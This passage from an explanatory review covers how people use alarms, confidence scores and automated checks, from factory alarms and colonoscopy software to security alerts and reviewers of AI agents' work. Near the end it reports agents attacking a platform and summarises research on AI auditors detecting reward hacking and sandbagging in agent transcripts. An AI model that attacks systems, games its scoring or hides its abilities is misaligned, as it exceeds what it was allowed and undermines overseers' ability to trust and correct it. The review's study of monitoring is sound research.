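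When people could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions. Those with the graded alarm made about nine fewer checks in every 68 alerts, because they often trusted a red light. They also completed more supply orders, whether or not they could check. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that checking slowed ordering only for people with the plain alarm, but the test of whether checking affected the two groups differently was far from significant.

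### Are more grades better?

Wiczorek and colleagues then gave 44 students the plain, three-stage or four-stage alarm, with no way to check. After practising, all of them learned the true precision of each signal. The plain-alarm group therefore had an accurate error rate, and the experiment tested what grading adds to one. The last two rows of the table again assume that people chose at random within each grade:

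| | Plain alarm | Three stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on red | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Acted on amber | – | – | 12 of 18 |
| Acted on yellow | – | 12 of 52 | 1 of 34 |
| Team's recall | 54% | 58% | 67% |
| Team's precision | 43% | 62% | 70% |

Wrong decisions fell significantly with each added stage. Wiczorek and colleagues attribute this entirely to fewer needless repairs, because misses did not differ significantly. Based on the response counts, misses seem to have fallen too, from about 14 to 10, but the groups of about 15 people were too small to confirm this.

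People didn't need the fourth stage to score better. With either graded alarm, the best strategy was to repair only the containers with a red light, which leads to 18 errors in 100 containers. Acting on amber made no difference because it was right half the time. By the same calculation, people made about 19 errors with four stages and about 23 with three. The extra stage helped because people almost completely stopped acting on yellow.

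This suggested that people might be treating the four stages as two. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested the idea by adding a fourth group, whose plain alarm had a stricter threshold and sounded only for cases that would have been amber or red. Its alarms were correct 69% of the time, but it missed about seven of the 30 faults, while the other versions missed one. Yet its users missed the fewest faults and had the highest combined sensitivity (d′). They all acted on every alarm and relied on every silence, whereas users of the other versions ignored many alerts.

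The four-stage alarm came second and was significantly better than the lenient plain alarm. Ten of its 14 users ignored nearly all the yellow lights. The three-stage alarm was not significantly better than the plain one this time, and the second task showed no differences.

A stricter threshold may therefore do more good than extra colours when nobody can check. But it did better only because people ignored so many alarms from the lenient version. If they had obeyed all of them, they would have missed one fault instead of seven, but made 39 needless repairs. Zirk and colleagues also doubt that manufacturers would sell an alarm that misses more events, since they could be held responsible. They think medicine may be an exception, because patients often worsen gradually, so a stricter threshold might only delay the alarm slightly.

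Little evidence supports using more than four stages. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, tested 48 people and found that they made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but found no significant difference between four and five. Zirk and colleagues describe an older experiment by Shurtleff in which alarms with four and eight stages both worked better than a plain one, but no graded version worked better than another.

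### Graded messages at an X-ray checkpoint

Security screeners always have the X-ray image in front of them, whereas people in the chemical plant had only the signal unless they opened an image. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in images of subway passengers' bags. 30% of the images contained one. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and students learned this figure at the start. Each student used a plain version that classified bags as "Danger" or "Safe", and a graded version that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases.

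The table shows how many bags in each category contained a forbidden item, and the sensitivity (d′) of the aid and its users. The results for the graded version at 70% and 80% are estimates calculated from Zhou's analysis of variance.

| | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 9 of 13 | 17 of 22 | 24 of 27 |
| "Warning" | 12 of 29 | 7 of 16 | 3 of 7 |
| "Possible safe" | 7 of 35 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 9 |
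| "Safe" | 2 of 23 | 2 of 42 | 1 of 57 |
| d′ of the aid alone | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.56 |
| d′ of students with plain version | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| d′ of students with graded version | about 2.2 | about 2.5 | 1.9 |

Zhou concludes that graded messages suit less reliable aids and that plain ones suit very reliable aids. Only the second claim has statistical support. Graded messages did significantly worse at 90% reliability (p = 0.003), but their small advantages at 70% and 80% could easily be due to chance.

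The analysis included only 18 students, six at each level of accuracy. With so few, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two versions only if the difference was about 0.8 in d′ or larger. One or two confused students could also have produced much of the poor result at the 90% level. Zhou excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, although this was one of the outcomes of interest.

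The 90% aid made ten errors in 100 bags, and six of them were among the 16 bags with an uncertain message. Those bags were about eight times as likely to be misclassified as the rest, compared with only about twice as likely for the 70% aid. This is evidence against Zhou's suggestion that the finer grades lose their value when an aid is almost always right. If the drop at 90% is real, the more likely causes are that students found four messages confusing or abandoned correct judgements when they saw an uncertain message.

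Zhou's aid also gave a confidence level when it raised no alarm, which the alarms in the chemical plant didn't do. This could help people find events the system missed. With the 90% aid, a screener who searched just the nine "Possible safe" bags could find two of the three items the aid missed. Finding the third would mean searching another 57 bags.

### Can people tell when a confidence score is wrong?

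Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each output. These scores are *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the outputs with a score of 70% are right. To be useful, scores must also be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and gives every output a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users decide which outputs to check.

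Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right half the time. People first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence (high, medium or low). In eight puzzles, the confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. In seven it was the reverse, and in five it was medium.

Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence shown matched the advice's accuracy, and by two points when it didn't. Showing high confidence in wrong advice led more people to give up a correct answer, and showing low confidence in correct advice led most people who had started with a wrong answer to reject the advice.

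The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels, but it doesn't compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Everyone used the same AI, whose label matched its accuracy (high when it was right, low when it was wrong) in only eight of 15 cases. Even a perfectly calibrated system would produce some mismatches, because it is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. The matching and mismatching cases were also different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the gap between them could come from the puzzles. Since nobody worked without confidence labels, the results can't show whether having them is better than having none.

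Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, compared whole systems in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. All versions of the AI were right 70% of the time, but their average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second experiment, participants read whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and were told whether their answers to ten practice photos were right.

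| AI's average confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the miscalibration, not told | 29% | – | 26% |
| Noticed the miscalibration, told | 76% | – | 74% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI, not told (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI, told (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Without help, about three-quarters of people failed to notice that the AI's confidence scores were ten points too high or too low, and this error reduced the benefit they got from the AI by about 40%. Telling people about the error barely helped. Those who learned that the AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. They trusted its answers less, although its accuracy was the same in every group.

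The wording of the disclosure may be one reason. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A more exact statement, such as "subtract ten points from each score", might have worked better. Li and colleagues also combined the disclosure with feedback, so the effect of either one alone is unknown.

### Using the score without benefiting from it

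In an experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, while the rest saw no confidence information.

The confidence information had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. But students did use it. When confidence was lower, they took longer and rejected more recommendations, both wrong and correct. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar pattern in McGuirl and Sarter's earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow the aid blindly, but many of them routinely rejected all low-confidence advice,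 even though some of it was right.

Changing the format of the score doesn't seem to help either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) reused their dot-image task and showed the aid's certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, or in words with or without a graphic. People performed about equally well with each format, but well below the level they would have reached by making the best use of the aid. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports that graded judgements from a 93% reliable aid also did no better than plain ones.

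These results differ from those in the chemical plant, probably because people had different information available. When nobody could check the alarms, only the colour of the light distinguished one from another, so even a crude response to it improved precision. In the dot and vehicle tasks, people could examine every case themselves, so the score could help only if they weighed it correctly against their own judgement. People are poor at this even when an aid gives no confidence score.

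### Showing the reasons for a recommendation

A confidence score can prompt users to check a recommendation, but it doesn't show them what to check. Another approach is to show how the system reached each recommendation, which researchers call *transparency*. In Tatasciore's experiment, students did half the missions with a display of the hazards the aid had taken into account and their expected effect on each vehicle. The display made students faster and more accurate, and they reported a lower workload. It worked equally well with and without confidence information.

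Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether this depends on how reliable the aid is. They gave 193 people a version of the vehicle task with an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. Everyone had read a description of its reliability, such as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable". One display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and a more transparent one also showed how it had calculated them. If the aid had overlooked a thunderstorm, for example, the storm's symbol was missing from the transparent display.

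With the basic display, people made less use of correct advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. This difference disappeared with the transparent display, but transparency did not help people reject wrong advice. They rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and only 65% of those from the more reliable one, about the same as with the basic display (67%). Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the reasons when they expected the aid to be right.

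The improvement in using correct advice partly reflects how it was measured. A response counted as a success only if the person both accepted the right plan and recognised whether the aid's information was accurate. The transparent display made inaccurate information easier to spot, so scores could have risen without any change in which plans people chose. But people with the transparent display did decide faster, taking 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.

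### Setting the grades for rare events

In the chemical-plant experiments with graded alarms and at Zhou's checkpoint, 30% of cases were critical events. Grades that work at this base rate have a very different meaning when events are rare. This is the precision of each signal from the four-stage alarm if its thresholds stay the same, with the share of missed events for green:

| Signal | 30% base rate | 10% base rate | 1% base rate |
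|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 88% | 64% | 14% |
| Amber | 50% | 21% | 2% |
| Yellow | 18% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Green | 3% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

At a base rate of 1%, six out of seven red lights are false alarms. Someone who learned to obey every red light at a base rate of 30% would soon stop trusting them, and a percentage score calibrated at that rate would be just as misleading. Developers can correct the scores by converting the odds, as they would for a system's overall precision, but they have to know the base rate where people will use the system.

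They could instead raise the threshold for red until 88% of red lights were real again. If the evidence is normally distributed, this detector would then show red for only about three in every 1,000 critical events. A detector of this quality can almost never identify a rare event with high confidence, and an accurate display has to reflect that. A red light that is real one time in seven is still worth responding to if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a needless response.

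Grading can be especially useful for rare events if people have time for some checks but not for all of them. In 1,000 cases with ten critical events, the four-stage alarm flags about 561. The table shows what a person would find by checking each grade without error:

| Signal | Checks | Events found | Checks per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33 | 4.7 | 7 |
| Amber | 130 | 3.0 | 43 |
| Yellow | 398 | 2.0 | 199 |

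With a plain alarm, a person would have to choose at random which of the 561 flagged cases to check, so 33 checks would find fewer than one of the ten events on average. With the graded alarm, 33 checks would find nearly five. Someone with time to check everything would find the same events with either alarm. Someone with no time to check could only choose which grades to obey, and would miss more than half of the events if they obeyed only the red lights.

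## Do the laboratory findings hold in real work?

Most participants in the disclosure experiments were students or crowdworkers who used an alarm for an hour or two and lost a few points when they made a mistake. Professionals know the evidence better, but they work long shifts, seldom meet a critical event and can seriously harm someone by missing one. Studies of trained staff have mostly compared different alarms or different cases, and have rarely compared staff who know about an alarm's errors with staff who don't. These studies can still show which problems remain when trained people already know that a system makes mistakes.

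### Fewer false alarms during colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. The most important are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp.

Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, followed 3,047 patients of eight specialists at a hospital in Seoul. The specialists worked without software or with one of two systems. Both systems found all 80 polyps in a set of test videos, but system A put boxes on harmless tissue in 3.2% of video frames, compared with 0.6% for system B.

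| | No software | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,591 | 763 | 693 |
| False alarms per minute of test video | – | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Adenomas found per patient | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Patients whose removed polyps were all unimportant (of those with any removed) | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

Compared with using no software, doctors using system B found adenomas in more patients and did not remove unimportant polyps more often. With system A, they removed more unimportant polyps but did not find adenomas in more patients. The team's recall can't be calculated from the detection rate, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. But the groups were similar in age, sex and bowel preparation, so a higher detection rate probably means doctors missed fewer.

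Doctors using either system inspected the bowel for an average of 7.6 minutes. At the false-alarm rates in the test videos, they would have seen about 25 false alarms per examination with system A and nine with system B. Chung and colleagues suspect a cry-wolf effect, but they did not record how doctors responded to each box, so distraction could explain the result equally well.

System B had also been trained on nearly three times as many polyps as system A, and it may have detected some in real patients that system A missed. Chung and colleagues did not assign patients to the groups at random, and their analysis adjusted for age, sex and inspection time, but not for which of the eight doctors did the examination.

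This study varied the alarm but did not vary what doctors were told about it. All eight doctors had attended the same orientation session and had used detection software in more than 50 colonoscopies before the study. Chung and colleagues recommend giving doctors comprehensive information about each product and training them to handle false alarms, but they tested neither. Their results suggest that general preparation and two months of practice were not enough to make system A useful.

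### Does the benefit last all day?

Few laboratory experiments last long enough to show what happens over a working day. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, compared earlier and later examinations among 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. In a doctor's first three examinations of the day, the detection rate was 49.9% with software and 39.4% without it. In later examinations, the software no longer had an advantage, and the rates were 39.9% with it and 40.9% without it.

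Huang and colleagues attribute this to alert fatigue. General tiredness is a less likely cause, since doctors without software did as well late in the day as early on. But the evidence is not conclusive. The detection rate changed by 11.5 points more with software than without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p of about 0.06, estimated from the published confidence intervals). They also report no measure of how doctors responded to the alarms.

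If the decline is real, a notice about false alarms would have to help with the seventh patient as well as the first, and an hour-long experiment can't show whether it does.

### Airport screeners who knew the error rates

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied professional screeners who had been told about their system's errors. The 99 screeners in the analysis searched 534 X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives. Simulated software drew a red frame around possible explosives but didn't look for guns or knives.

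All the screeners learned the software's hit rate and false alarm rate, and that a frame could mark something harmless while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. They then practised on 66 images with feedback. The software marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 false alarms, so its recall was 75% and its precision 60%. One group's false alarms all fell on bags without a prohibited item, another's all fell on bags with a gun or knife, and a third group's were split evenly between the two.

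The screeners found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, depending on the group. Since the software marked only 48 of the 64, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 it missed. They did not assume that a bag without a frame was safe.

Screeners who saw misleading frames missed about eight percentage points more of the knives than screeners whose false alarms fell only on harmless bags. Even in the group that saw the largest number of misleading frames, only 16 of the 32 knives were in a bag with one. If the frames caused the whole difference, they lowered detection in those bags by about 16 percentage points.

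The screeners recognised many of these frames as false alarms but didn't always find the knife. After dismissing a frame, they still had to search the rest of the bag. The instructions had described this kind of error. Screeners might have missed more knives without the instructions, but there was no uninformed group for comparison.

Prohibited items were also far more common than at a real airport checkpoint, appearing in 24% of the images rather than about 2% to 4%. Most of those at airports are artificial images or test items used to keep screeners alert. At those rates, if half of the prohibited items were bombs, as in the experiment, only 10% to 18% of the same software's alarms would be correct. Huegli and colleagues expect misleading frames to do more harm when targets are rarer.

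They recommend telling screeners to send every bag that sets off an alarm for a second search, and to keep looking for other items themselves. This resembles the binding orders that Manzey and colleagues suggested for alarms nobody can check. Screeners would no longer have to decide how far to trust an alarm, but about seven in every 100 bags without explosives would be sent for a second search.

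### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University tested how AI predictions affect people who monitor hospital patients remotely. The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in the study each assessed ten patients, with vital signs and laboratory results on the screen, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, or both.

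According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% when the AI was most wrong. Participants performed better when they were more concerned about patients with an emergency and less concerned about those without one. If the researchers measured the difference between these two levels of concern, a fall of more than 100% means that participants worried more about patients without an emergency than about those with one.

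The notes on the data did little to stop participants from following a misleading prediction, even when the notes didn't support it. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

The researchers conclude that good AI and brief training are not enough to make such a system safe. Their experiment supports the point about AI better than the point about training, because it compared kinds of AI help but not kinds of training. It included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff. Participants rated their concern rather than deciding whether to call for help, so the results can't be converted into recall or precision.

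Morey and colleagues want a machine to show people how its model of the world is wrong, even when the machine cannot detect this itself. A stated error rate does much less than that, because it is the same for every patient.

### When one alert in 10,000 is real

Computer security offers an extreme example of rare events. Analysts in a security operations centre read alerts from software that monitors an organisation's computers and networks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large site where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

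That figure is the precision of the alerts, so about 9,999 in every 10,000 were false or at least unrelated to an attack. Adding a second filter with the error rates of the example alarm (90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate) would raise precision only to 0.09%. For half of the remaining alerts to be real, the filter could let through no more than about one in every 11,000 false alerts.

Such alerts can still be worth checking. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. If investigating a real alert always prevented a breach of that size, checking each alert would be worth up to $488. The true limit is lower, because many attacks would not lead to such a breach and one attack can set off many alerts.

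Security analysts don't have time to investigate every alert. According to Ndichu and colleagues, they cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too much on the software's severity scores. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

These analysts would learn nothing new from a notice that almost all alerts are false. A separate figure for each type of alert would be more informative, but such figures are hard to measure when attacks are this rare. If one type has produced 10,000 alerts, none of them real, its true precision could statistically still be as high as 0.03%, three times the site's average. Even a record that long therefore can't show that this type is less useful than the others.

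### People who check the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing a program or finding information on the web, and a person often has to decide whether to accept the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automated check caught in two, and had a defect that the check missed in the other two.

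The automated check worked like an alarm that missed half of all defects but never flagged correct code. When it raised no alarm, the code was correct only about half the time. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code. Every participant read this, so the experiment shows how people perform after a general warning but cannot isolate the warning's effect.

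Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects in the analysis. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they didn't fix a defect as when they did. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

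After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Everyone got the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The feedback did not make participants' confidence a better guide to whether the code was right.

A visible failure may make people more careful for only a short time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference was significant (p = 0.046), but those 11 tasks came from only six people. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure as before one (40% and 39%).

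Making an agent's work easier to inspect has had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display to help people check the work of a web-browsing agent. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster than with the existing display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

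With so few people, the test could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Interviews and comments in this series of studies suggest why people accept wrong answers. Participants often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, but the error was in how it carried out one of the steps. A general reminder that agents make mistakes wouldn't tell them which step to check.

Some agents repeatedly ask for permission while they work. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They report no new experiment. Approval requests that look the same before every step have the same weakness as a disclaimer beside every output.

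### AI auditors and their false alarms

AI agents can produce more text than people can read. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Semafor reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and that many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words, so the investigators had AI do much of the reading.

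Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well AI models find misbehaviour in agent transcripts, using a collection of 10,919 published by the research organisation METR (2025). With the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task, and around 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had induced most of the sandbagging by instructing the models to do it, and had then removed the instructions from the transcripts.

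A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts the best recall for reward hacking at about 98%. It also gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real cases, which is a precision of 40%. With a recall of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%, that would require about 3% of transcripts to contain misbehaviour. If it is rarer, reviewers face many more false alarms for each real case:

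| Transcripts with misbehaviour | Real cases flagged, per 10,000 transcripts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The false alarm rate is hard to measure. METR's staff estimate that about 6% of the 8,229 transcripts they did not review by hand have the wrong label. If an auditor flagged 5% of those transcripts, all of its alarms might appear to be false even though many were right.

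Hall and Thompson measured the AI auditors but not the people who would have to check their alarms. It is reasonable to infer from their numbers that reviewers would be overwhelmed, but nobody has yet tested how many real cases reviewers would dismiss. That number probably depends on whether the auditor points to a short passage or leaves the reviewer to search a transcript as long as several books.

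Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough where people must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. For that purpose, stated error rates are essential. If an auditor has recall r and false alarm rate f, and flags a share q of all transcripts, the base rate b follows from

q = rb + f(1 − b)

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

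Suppose the auditor flags 6% of transcripts, with a recall of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The estimated base rate of misbehaviour is then 0.01/0.93, or about 1.1%. If the false alarm rate is really 4%, the estimate nearly doubles to 2.1%. A reviewer can make this calculation without checking any alarms, but when misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the stated false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot.

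### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. These instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, which might not pass the figures on to the person watching the screen.

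Article 14 of the Act requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output and override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on what a system produces. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular warning. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet these demands at each decision.

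As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Whether the duties already bind most providers depends on that amendment, and organisations can check this in the current consolidated text. The Act does not list ordinary coding assistants as a high-risk use, so these duties would not normally cover the kind of programming that Dissanayake and colleagues studied.

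Article 13 does not specify which measure of accuracy providers must report. The provider of the example alarm could state its overall accuracy of 90% and leave out its precision. The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy might not make the provider disclose precision, because the overall accuracy is 90% at every base rate. Requiring providers to state precision at the base rate where people will use the system would be more informative.

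Even then, telling overseers that the alarm makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough. Huegli and colleagues' screeners knew the error rates and had read about misleading frames, yet those frames still made them miss knives. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers knew that the automated check was incomplete, yet they left most of the silent defects in place. The information may still have done some good, since neither study had a group that went without it. In the experiments that did compare warned and unwarned people, warnings had small and inconsistent effects.

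Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A warning about automation bias could do this to a doctor who sees 25 false boxes in an examination, or to a reviewer with 500 false alarms to read. To act on the warning, the doctor needs a system with fewer false alarms, and the reviewer needs either fewer false alarms or enough time to check them.
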